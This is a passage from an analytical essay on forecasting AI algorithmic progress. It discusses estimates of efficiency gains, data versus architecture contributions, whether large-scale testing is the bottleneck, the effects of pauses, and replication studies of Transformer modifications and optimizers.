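| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models | about 6× (range 1× to 50×) | 4.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best methods | about 9× (range 3× to 40×) | 3.8 months |
| Lines through models of equal capability | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 16× to 60× | 2 to 3 months |
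| Ho's own guess | All training, including post-training | about 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) | 3.6 months |

Ho adds that the guess in the last row might change from one day to the next. Over three years, threefold progress a year compounds to a factor of 27, and tenfold progress a year to a factor of 1,000. The two rates therefore differ by a factor of 37 in effective compute, far more than the gain reported in any ordinary efficiency paper. For most forecasts, it would be better to work on estimating the base rate than on listing exciting papers.

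The threefold figure comes from pretraining, and Ho notes that none of the published estimates fully captures improvements in post-training. Those improvements can be large. Like the OpenAI models described earlier, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same pretraining loss, but they score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, IT之家 reports. A forecaster who uses a pretraining trend can add something for new ways of teaching models to reason without double counting, because the trend never included such methods. The objection to a bonus applies in full only when the trend and the paper concern the same kind of progress.

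People inside the laboratories attribute much of recent AI progress to better methods. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said on the same day that many recent gains came from better algorithms and not only from more compute. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

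Neither statement comes with a percentage, but the fit by Ho and colleagues gives a rough one. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and about 0.3 of that, a little over half, would have happened with no increase in compute. The true share could be higher. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude models. If they overestimated it more for recent models than for old ones, their fits understate how much of the progress came from better methods. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure Anthropic disclosed, under 10^26 FLOP for most of its 2026 models, includes post-training. A reply there adds that the largest models could have used more, since the figure covers only "most" of them.

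### How much of the trend is data

In all these estimates, "algorithmic progress" means any improvement that compute doesn't explain. Ho finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone produced the result. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would make the later recipe about a million times more efficient. Yet the two networks are similar. DeepSeek-V3 has mixture-of-experts layers and newer versions of a few other components, but these changes can hardly account for a factor of a million.

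Better training data could account for much of the difference. Ho credits Beren Millidge with the best argument for data. Early language models learned from largely unsorted web pages, while recent ones learn from heavily processed text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks developers test them on. Alibaba's Qwen3 performs vastly better than Meta's much older Llama 2, though their architectures are almost the same. Developers also pay for expert-written examples on a scale that would make little sense if data were unimportant. Surge AI, one supplier, reached more than a billion dollars in revenue. Another possibility is that a few methods save more as training compute grows. In that case, the measured rate depends on which old method one compares with and, as Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, on how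 often one measures.

In September 2026 two researchers tested the split directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes, which include the architecture, optimizer and training schedule, run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The collections run from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. The researchers then trained small models from scratch on combinations of recipes and collections, using between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP for each model.

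The researchers could not compare the models by pretraining loss because they had been trained on different text. They instead used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. For each newer recipe or dataset, they found how much compute it needed to match the score of the 2019 version. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data increased compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0, or about 51 percent a year, and six years of better recipes increased it by a factor of 3.7, or about 24 percent a year.

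Together the improvements were worth 57 percent a year, which compounds to about 15-fold over the six years. The researchers found that data and recipe had mostly independent effects on the benchmark score, with a simple sum of the two explaining 88 percent of the variation. But gains that add up in scores need not multiply in compute, and here they clearly didn't. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give 44-fold, which overestimates the joint gain about threefold, even though each measurement came from the same experiment.

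The researchers were cautious about what the result means for large models. A training run of 10^26 FLOP is ten million times larger than their largest. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit greatly from carefully chosen text, whereas a large model may do better with a bigger and less selective collection. Much research on recipes also aims to keep very large training runs stable or to make it practical for a model to handle long documents, and a small test can't detect these benefits. All their models used the same short context length and the same way of dividing text into tokens, which excluded some improvements. The choice of benchmarks probably mattered too, because a filter that favours educational pages should help with multiple-choice questions about school subjects but might help less with programming.

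The experiment is therefore good evidence about small models and multiple-choice tests, but at best weak evidence about the frontier. A different line of reasoning leads to a similar split. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post by Steven Byrnes, estimates the combined effect of the known improvements to the core learning algorithm since the Transformer. Byrnes allows a factor of two or three for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for five other well-known changes combined, and another factor of two for anything the list omits. The product is below 10 for the whole period since 2018, or about 30 percent a year.

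Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this drop could combine a factor of 6 from lower hardware prices, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software that uses the chips more efficiently, and 8 from better data. Byrnes chose these four guesses to fit the total, so they show only that the explanation is possible. Byrnes also admits to having no experience training language models.

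Byrnes also identifies a second kind of double counting, which is the more valuable part of the post. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic improvements were worth about fourfold a year, with many gains of about 1.2 times, some of about 2 times and very occasionally one of 10 times. Byrnes suspects that part of this is work that merely keeps larger clusters running well. If a company uses 60 percent of its chips' theoretical speed and then buys more chips, its use might drop to 40 percent because the chips spend longer waiting for one another. Engineers who get the figure back to 60 percent might fairly call that a 1.5-fold improvement. But a forecaster who projected compute from the number of chips, assuming 60 percent use throughout, has already counted it. Forecasters are especially likely to count gains from papers on faster training software twice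 in this way.

Ho is not fully convinced that data explains the trend. Some estimates exclude models that learned from other models' outputs, as Ho and colleagues did with distilled models, and still find fast progress. The sources of progress may also be changing. From 2022 to 2024, developers mostly built larger models and trained them on better text, with a nearly unchanged design. Since then, they have adopted new forms of attention, new optimizers such as Muon, and large-scale reinforcement learning. An experiment that covers only public recipes through 2025 captures little of this change.

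If data has contributed most of the gain, a forecaster should give less weight to papers on architectures and optimizers, however many there are. In the small-model experiment, all the public improvements to recipes together added 24 percent a year. Even if the flow of such improvements doubled, and none of them overlapped with better data, the yearly gain would be only 1.24 times as large. Much of the work on data never appears in a paper, because it consists of buying examples from experts and building private practice tasks. The part that does appear is unusually easy to automate, since an agent can try a new filter on a small model and measure the result. But filtering the same web pages can't yield gains forever. Unless text written by models can replace what the web no longer supplies, the largest part of the past trend may slow down. In that case, a forecaster who simply extends the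 trend will be too optimistic, even without adding a bonus for papers.

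## The view that large-scale testing is the bottleneck

Extending the past trend assumes that methods will keep entering frontier models at about the same rate as before. Some forecasters think this rate depends on how many large experiments a laboratory can afford. They argue that researchers have plenty of ideas, but small tests can't show which will help at frontier scale. Large tests can, but a laboratory can run only a few, so promising methods wait to be tested.

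The case for this view rests partly on remarks like those of Sholto Douglas and Alex Paino, quoted earlier, about changes that help small models but not large ones. If a new method ruins a frontier run, the laboratory also loses the money and whatever else it could have trained on those chips, so it will want strong evidence before including one. Methods can also interfere with each other. One might require the numbers inside the network to be in a particular format, while another speeds up training by always keeping them in a different format. Engineers then have to drop one or find a way to reconcile them, which takes knowledge of the whole system. Among 20 candidate methods there are 190 pairs that could clash like this, and an outsider's small experiment on a simple model will reveal few of the clashes.

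Researchers learn which ideas are worth testing partly by watching large runs, and runs at a new scale are rare. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* said that the company treated each whole number in the GPT series as a hundredfold increase. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites growth in training compute of four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes about three years. The GPT-4.5 run also shows how much a team can discover only at full size. At one point its estimated time to completion was about two years, and the estimate fell as engineers fixed problems during the run.

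### How many large tests a laboratory can afford

The larger a test has to be, the tighter the bottleneck. Suppose a laboratory uses 10^26 FLOP a year for its final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that such runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. At that ratio, the laboratory has 9 × 10^26 FLOP left, enough for nine experiments of 10^26 FLOP each, 90 at a tenth of that size or 900 at a hundredth. Each comparison may need one run with the method and one without, which would halve these numbers. Much of the remaining compute also goes to other work, such as post-training experiments and models that are never released.

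Laboratories don't publish the size of test at which they accept a method. One outsider guesses, without first-hand evidence, that they typically validate new training methods within a factor of 100 of the final compute. In that case the laboratory in the example could make up to 450 comparisons a year, so it would not be severely short of tests. If one in 20 succeeded, it would adopt more than 20 new methods a year, whereas Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 together contain 36 from about a decade of research. Testing would be a much tighter bottleneck if it had to be done within a factor of ten of the final compute, or if the laboratory needed most of its experimental compute for other work.

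Let X be the compute that a laboratory spends on these experiments in a year, c the compute for one adequate test, and p the share of tests that succeed. The number of methods it adopts in a year is then

n = p × X / c.

More papers can raise n only through p, which requires that they include better candidates and that researchers can recognize them.

### Evidence from methods that began small

Barnett's catalogue of those 36 innovations is the main evidence that compute is less of a constraint than this argument suggests. Barnett asked which of them researchers could still have developed under a government cap on compute. Capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half, and so would limiting researchers to eight Nvidia H100 chips. Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls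 on AI chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

A cap on total FLOP and a cap on the number of chips rule out different innovations. ZeRO, a way to split the data structures used in training a model among many chips so that no chip has to hold them all, took a negligible number of operations to develop. But its inventors used hardware that could perform about 5 × 10^16 operations a second, roughly equivalent to 50 H100s. They could have met almost any cap on total FLOP, but not a cap of eight chips.

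Among innovations whose experiments used more than a negligible amount of compute, that amount grew by a factor of 2.53 a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.86 to 3.38. Computation per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so the cost of the experiments behind a typical innovation nearly doubled annually. If the trend continues, the median compute used in these experiments will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and Barnett thinks that caps at that level may slow progress. But researchers tend to use more compute when they have more chips, so this growth doesn't prove that useful methods have become harder to develop on small budgets.

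A more serious limitation is that the figures leave out failed attempts and most later tests at scale, which are what the queue argument is about. If a laboratory ran 20 large tests to find one method that worked, the catalogue would include only the first small experiment on the successful one. The figures also overstate the compute that researchers under a cap would need, because those researchers would economize. Barnett expects that they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and turn to innovations that need less compute. The catalogue therefore shows that inventing a useful method often takes little compute, but identifying it among the failures could still take a great deal.

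### If compute grows more slowly

A shortage of compute should therefore affect the testing of ideas more than their supply. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives two reasons to expect one. Further growth would cost hundreds of billions of dollars with uncertain returns, so investors will probably expand in steps and check the revenue before each one. Larger projects also take longer to go from first plans to finished product.

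Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth would do to METR's *time horizon*. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI agent completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(G × C)

dG/dt = κ × G^(1−β) × X^λ.

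Y is the time horizon and F is an unknown function of effective compute. The second equation gives the speed of algorithmic progress when experimental compute, X, is its only input. κ, β and λ are positive constants.

Dividing the second equation by G gives the growth rate of G, κ × X^λ / G^β. The denominator rises with G, so a fixed amount of experimental compute produces slower and slower progress. To keep G growing at a constant rate, a laboratory has to keep increasing X, and the growth rate of G settles at λ/β times that of X. If training and experimental compute grow together and F is a power law, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute, so it halves if the growth rate of compute halves.

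In the model, progress depends on growth in compute because of β, the assumption that improvements become harder to find. A queue of ideas waiting for large-scale tests limits the pace of progress but doesn't make it depend on *growth* in compute. Suppose that an adequate test always takes a hundredth of the compute of a frontier run. If frontier runs and the experimental budget both grow fourfold, or both stop growing, X/c is unchanged and the laboratory can run exactly as many tests as before. The assumption that improvements become harder to find is hard to reconcile with the claim that laboratories have a long list of good ideas waiting, unless they test the best ones first and the rest are much worse.

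Whitfill and colleagues checked the first equation against the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share nearly the same methods. On logarithmic scales, a single slope for time horizon against compute explained 91 percent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. Adjusting for models whose size was poorly matched to the amount of training text raised this to 95 percent. They did not consider this decisive because they had only two families and the gains may level off in the largest models. The check also doesn't test the second equation, which is the one that matters for untested methods.

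The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumes that the 2029–2030 growth rate continues afterwards. Under these assumptions, an agent that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. For example, if growth in the time horizon halved in 2028, a milestone expected in 2029 on the old trend would come one year late, and one expected in 2035 would come seven years late.

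The seven-year figure therefore depends on a particular spending plan and on assuming that experimental compute is the only input to research. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little. By the paper's rough calculation, halving only the growth of compute would then reduce growth in the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. Adding AI researchers could change the result a great deal, but the model excludes them by design.

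The dates are now too late to use as a baseline, because the trend behind them ends in 2025 and METR has since estimated that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, many forecasters shortened their timelines after that report. But Anthropic's research compute also grew, so its faster progress doesn't refute the link between compute and progress. Testing that link would require a laboratory whose compute had stopped growing.

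### Whether research could speed up greatly on fixed compute

Suppose AI agents multiplied the research labour in such a laboratory by ten. A common way to model the result is

P = L^α × X^(1−α),

where P is effective research effort, L is labour and α is the weight of labour. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.67 for α at OpenAI, which would make research about 4.7 times as productive. With equal weights for labour and compute, the factor is 3.2. If each experiment needs a fixed amount of both, ten times the labour achieves nothing unless there are more chips. Two of Cunningham's co-authors had tried to measure how far labour can replace experimental compute, using changes in their relative prices, and the later paper calls the findings inconclusive. As a cheap improvement, it suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers,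 twice the compute, or both.

People who doubt a large speed-up add that agents use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. But OpenAI presumably gave the agents that compute because it found their work more valuable than the experiments it could have run instead. Agents can also reduce the compute that an experiment needs by finding bugs before a run starts, stopping hopeless runs early or making the training code faster. If they halve c in the formula for n, a laboratory can test twice as many methods on the same chips.

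AI systems may also choose better experiments, which doubters consider the hardest part of research to automate. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from half the time for Claude models from 2025. Choosing a good next step in a project is easier than predicting which method will work in a model a thousand times larger, but the result weakens the case that judgment is a permanent human advantage.

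For progress to keep accelerating with no growth in compute or staff, a gain in capability has to increase research enough to produce a still larger gain. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as a product of three quantities:

r × e × m > 1.

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort both tripled each year, so r is 1. m is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index when the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by one, which they put at about 6.5. e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index, and it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

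They then estimated e very roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported being about four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent a point, well below 15 percent, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also think e is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

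This margin could disappear under different growth rates. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guessed, and research effort still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below their estimate of e. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. The calculation therefore can't settle the question until someone measures both growth rates over the same period.

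Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment that gives a more direct reason for doubt. METR let agents spend increasing amounts on making the small nanoGPT model train faster. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their returns fell much faster than the returns from paying people, and performance roughly levelled off in the low thousands of dollars per run. If that is typical, agents will quickly use up the easy improvements to a given training recipe. However, the agents' performance curve came from a single run, and a task with one small model is weak evidence of what agents could do with a laboratory's whole research programme.

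### When better methods need more compute

Fixed compute could hold back progress even if testing were free. Suppose that the best new methods help only in larger models than anyone can yet train. In the usual model, capability Q rises with the product of methods and compute:

Q = G × C.

In their appendix, Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case in which methods are useful only up to the available compute:

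Q = min(G, C) × C.

Let G and C both start at 100 in arbitrary units, so that Q is 10,000 in either model. Automated researchers now raise G to 1,000 while C stays at 100. In the usual model, capability rises tenfold. In the extreme case it doesn't change at all, because the new methods have too little compute to work with. If C later rises to 1,000 as well, Q jumps to a million, and a tenfold increase in compute has produced a hundredfold increase in capability. (Whether real methods behave at all like this is a separate empirical question, and the evidence on it is disputed.)

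The appendix also includes a reply. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models *because* they expected compute to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods that would work well only with compute they would never have, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems would look for methods that made better use of the compute they had, as academic researchers already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. Barnett similarly expects that researchers under a cap would turn to less compute-intensive innovations.

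The reply makes a lasting standstill unlikely, but nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found. A forecaster who expects compute to level off should therefore lower the growth rate of G, but not to zero, and should also give less credit to methods whose advantage appears only as models grow and relatively more to those that improve training at current sizes.

### What happens to untested methods in a pause

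Anthropic provided a small real case when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (WSOC-TV, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI developers need to slow down, though not stop. He called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up for some of the delay but by no means all (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026).

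Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a much smaller estimate of the effect of the six-week delay. Using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland estimates that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If it did so throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland estimates, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and slows the research itself, while the six-week delay happens once and leaves most research running.

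These are outputs of a model, so they can't show that large runs matter little. Someone who believed that only frontier runs reveal which methods work would expect the delay to set progress back by much more than three days. Amodei's expectation is also about Anthropic's next model, while Lifland's estimate is about the date of a capability that is still several models away. The next model could be several weeks late without much changing that date.

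Methods that researchers find during those six weeks can shorten the delayed run. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, it rises about 14 percent in six weeks, and at tenfold a year it rises about 30 percent. A training run planned for 90 days could then reach the same result 11 to 21 days sooner, making up a quarter to a half of the delay. This assumes that research continues at full speed and that everything it finds works in the large model. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true. On the first, UA.News reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following.

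The effect of a longer pause depends on which runs it stops. If a laboratory delays only its final run, it can use the idle chips for medium-sized tests and may end the pause with fewer methods waiting to be tested. If a rule forbids all runs above a certain size, methods that have passed every permitted test accumulate without being tested at larger scales. When the rule ends, the laboratory can adopt them only as fast as it can test them at scale. With 100 methods waiting and room for 20 large tests a year, clearing the backlog would take five years even if no new methods were added.

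The quality of the backlog may also fall as the pause goes on. Douglas said in the 2024 interview that a team that keeps improving efficiency without doing large runs may end up with methods that don't scale, so it has to keep investing in large runs. Researchers who spend two years improving small models will choose each new method because it works well with the previous ones at that size. If an early method then fails at frontier scale, many of the later ones could be useless there too.

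Even so, progress may not resume where it stopped. At three- to tenfold a year, a one-year ban on large runs would leave a stock of methods, untested at scale, that together give a 3- to 10-fold gain in small models. If half of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, carried over to large models, the first large run after the ban would have 1.7 to 3.2 times as much effective compute, in addition to any gain from newer chips. Such a jump could undo part of the delay just when capabilities were becoming dangerous. This may be one reason felipecalerof warns, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, that a pause that begins and ends too early may gain no time in the critical period, or even lose some.

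## How many published gains survive in larger models

If laboratories can run only a limited number of large tests, the number of methods they adopt depends on the share of those tests that succeed. Nobody outside the laboratories has measured that share at frontier scale. Several teams have measured a similar share in small models by putting many published methods into one codebase and checking which still help. A few methods can also be traced publicly from their first paper to very large models.

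### Transformer variants in one codebase, 2021

Four years after the Transformer appeared, most widely used models contained few of the many changes researchers had proposed. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt dozens of these changes in a single Google codebase (*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, 2021). They trained each version with the same data and settings as an unmodified model of 223 million parameters, and in most cases kept either the parameter count or the computation roughly constant.

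The unmodified model finished with a pretraining loss of 1.838. Of the 51 variants in the results, 15 finished lower, but only six of those did so without adding parameters or slowing training. Five of the six were versions of a "gated" activation function, which multiplies two transformed copies of a layer's input together. The sixth was RMSNorm, a simplified way of keeping the numbers inside the network in range. Mixture-of-experts layers also helped, but they added many parameters.

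Most of the original papers had reported gains, so Narang and colleagues checked whether their own code or settings were at fault. They asked the creators of 12 methods whether the new code was correct, and all six who answered said it was. They also tested 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. The best lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182 at the same point in training. They conjectured that the gain from a change may depend strongly on details of its implementation, and thought it plausible that many gains do not carry over to other code or other tasks. Consistent with this, several of the more successful architectures had come from the codebase used for the test.

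The methods that passed have done well since. Gated activations and RMSNorm are now standard in open models such as Llama and Qwen, and the largest Llama 3 model used roughly a million times as much training compute as these tests. A gain that another team can reproduce in a small model therefore deserves much more weight than one that only its inventors have reported. (Adoption is not fully independent evidence, since model developers read the 2021 results too.)

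### The Tencent replication

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), a team at Tencent, repeated the exercise with newer methods and larger models. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* tests 19 modifications, though it reports 20 because it counts the unmodified baseline. Ten of the 19 alter attention, the step in which each token gathers information from earlier tokens. The rest alter the activation function, the normalization or the connections between layers.

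Each model had about 1.2 billion parameters and trained on the same 23 billion tokens with the same optimizer and settings. Each run used about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP. The team compared the models by their average accuracy on 12 tests of knowledge, reading and common sense.

Two runs of an identical recipe give slightly different scores, because training starts from random parameters. To measure this *noise floor*, the team trained the baseline three times, and it scored 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53 percent. The mean is 48.29 and the standard deviation about 0.208 points. A method that scores x percent then gets

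z = (x − 48.29) / 0.208,

the number of standard deviations by which it differs from the baseline. Values between −2 and 2 are easily explained by chance.

If none of the 19 changes had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5 percent level would be 1 − 0.95^19, or 62 percent. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5 percent by the number of tests. To count as significant, a change then needs a p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if the change had no effect) below about 0.0026, which corresponds to a z of about 3.

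Six changes improved on the baseline (z above 2), six did worse (z below −2), and seven were indistinguishable from it. Only two of the improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm, survived the correction. Softpick gives an attention weight of exactly zero to every token that would have received less than an equal share. HybridNorm moves the normalization step in part of each layer from before the computation to after it.

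The team then trained 12 of the changes at 3 billion parameters. With HybridNorm, training broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 from each of three random starts. Normalizing after the computation is known to let the signal's variance grow with depth, and the larger model had 28 layers instead of 24. That left one change out of 19 that had both passed the correction and trained successfully at the larger size.

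| Change | Points gained at 1.2 billion parameters | Corrected p-value | Points gained at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | +0.93 | 0.00015 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | +0.67 | 0.027 | training failed |
| QK-Norm | +0.53 | 0.23 | +1.39 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | +0.34 | 1.00 | +1.69 |
| Hyper-connections (simplified) | −2.03 | below 0.001 | training failed |
| Sigmoid attention | −16.12 | below 0.001 | −18.03 |

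One in 19 probably understates the share of changes that work, because the correction that guards against false alarms also misses real but modest gains. In this study, a change had to add about 0.63 points to pass. The baseline gained 1.6 points when the team moved to the larger model, which took about 2.5 times as much compute. On that rough scale, 0.63 points corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4×. A gain of 1.1× would add only about 0.17 points, less than the standard deviation among identical runs. So the test could not have confirmed the gains of 10 or 20 percent that laboratories describe as compounding.

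Judging by the larger models, several of the changes that failed the correction are probably real improvements. All seven promising changes that finished training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline there, by 1.2 points on average, compared with 0.5 points at the smaller size. The seven share a single baseline run, so an unusually low score on that run would inflate all their gains. But the score would have to be low by more than four of the smaller model's standard deviations to account for even the smallest gain.

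Their order changed a great deal, though. Softpick fell from first of the seven to fifth or lower, while the combination of QK-Norm (which normalizes two of the quantities that attention compares) and GeGLU (a gated activation) rose to first. With one run of each, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a laboratory could use tests of this size to discard bad changes but not to choose among the good ones.

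The two official successes are also less certain than their p-values imply, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. A test that allows for this, using three runs each of Softpick and the baseline, gives a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplying that by 19 gives about 0.10, which would not pass. HybridNorm had only one run at the smaller size, so the evidence for it is even weaker. The same experiments support anything from no successes to about seven, depending on how strict the standard is.

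Zhao and colleagues also found that pretraining loss can greatly understate the damage a method does. With sigmoid attention, which drops the requirement that a token's attention weights add up to one, the loss was only 2.4 percent above the baseline's, but accuracy fell by 16 points. On a test of recalling a particular word from earlier in a passage, accuracy fell almost to zero. A 2.4 percent increase in loss can correspond to a large waste of compute, so a careful researcher would have rejected the method on loss alone. But sigmoid attention still had a lower loss than another method that did far less harm.

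The study has limits, which the team largely acknowledges. The team chose the 19 changes to cover several kinds of modification rather than sampling at random, and each change already had a published evaluation in a model of at least half a billion parameters. The team did not tune settings for individual methods, and it trained the 3-billion-parameter models on only about eight tokens per parameter, well below the usual rule of thumb of 20. Each of those runs used about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, so a run of 10^26 FLOP is about 250,000 times larger.

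### Optimizers and poorly tuned baselines

Leaving settings alone is a particular problem in tests of optimizers. Most laboratories long used one called AdamW, although paper after paper reported an alternative that was 1.4 to 2 times as fast. A Stanford team tested ten of these alternatives in models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, first posted in September 2025, found that none was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. (This is a different team from the Wen and colleagues who trained a model to predict research results.)

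The main cause of the overstated speed-ups was a poorly tuned learning rate, which sets how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step. Many of the earlier papers used the value from the published recipe for GPT-3. In a model of 100 million parameters, tuning it made AdamW up to twice as fast. Suppose AdamW needs 100 units of compute when tuned but 200 with a poor learning rate, and a carefully tuned new optimizer needs 90. Comparing the new optimizer with the poorly tuned AdamW gives a speed-up of 2.2×, but the real gain is 1.1×.

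Wen and colleagues avoided this by tuning every optimizer separately. For models of up to about half a billion parameters, they changed one setting at a time and kept going until no change helped. To express the results as speed-ups, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at each model size,

L(D) = a × D^(−b) + c,

where D is the number of training tokens and a, b and c are fitted constants. If a new optimizer reached some loss with D_new tokens, they used the curve to find the number D_AdamW that AdamW would have needed, and the speed-up is D_AdamW / D_new.

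The best speed-up over AdamW fell from 1.4× in the smallest models to about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the gain no longer showed up on benchmarks. After 193 billion tokens, AdamW averaged 67.15 percent on ten tests, while Muon, one of the best newer optimizers, averaged 66.98 percent. These speed-ups also measure savings in tokens rather than computation. Muon and similar optimizers do extra computation at each step, which a good implementation can keep below 10 percent, so a 1.1× gain in tokens may save very little compute.

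The team extrapolated from 16 runs that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. That forecast is the weakest part of the work because, at 1.2 billion parameters, the team predicted the best settings from smaller models instead of searching for them, and reported a full check of the prediction only for AdamW. The advantage of Muon-like optimizers also grew when a model of a given size was trained on more text, as many commercial models are.

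A Swiss group published a second benchmark at almost the same time, with different results. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained roughly 2,900 models using about 30,000 GPU-hours. In their largest models, which had 720 million parameters, two variants of AdamW called AdEMAMix and MARS performed clearly better than the other optimizers, whereas Wen and colleagues had found that Muon beat MARS.

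Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size, the number of tokens the model processes before each update to its weights. The Swiss group did its most extensive tuning with batches of at most about 0.1 million tokens, while the Stanford team used at least 0.4 million. Small batches favour methods that average out noise. At 720 million parameters the Swiss batches were larger, but the two groups still chose different learning rates. Large training runs use large batches, so the Stanford set-up is closer to practice on this point. Even so, two careful groups ranked the same optimizers differently, so a forecaster can learn little from a single paper's claim to have beaten AdamW.

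The same weakness may affect the Tencent study, which used a learning rate of 0.0003 for every model. Wen and colleagues found that values of 0.004 to 0.008 generally worked best for models of about half a billion parameters. Larger models usually need lower rates, and the two teams used different code and data, but a gap of more than tenfold suggests that the Tencent baseline may have been poorly tuned. Some of the apparent improvements might disappear against a better baseline, and some of the methods that failed might do better with other settings.

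### Muon, from speed contests to trillion-parameter models

Developers have since used Muon to train some of the largest open models, even though the test results suggest it is a poor choice for a large model. Keller Jordan and others introduced it in late 2024 for a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible. Most of a network's parameters are in matrices. AdamW adjusts each number in a matrix separately, while Muon treats the matrix as a whole and makes the proposed adjustment about equally strong in every direction, so that a few directions don't dominate.

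In mathematical terms, any matrix M can be written as U Σ V^T, where the numbers in Σ, the singular values, give its strength in each direction. Muon replaces M with approximately U V^T, which sets all these strengths to 1. Computing U and V directly would be slow, so Muon first scales the matrix down and then applies a simple formula several times, which changes each singular value s to

a × s + b × s³ + c × s⁵.

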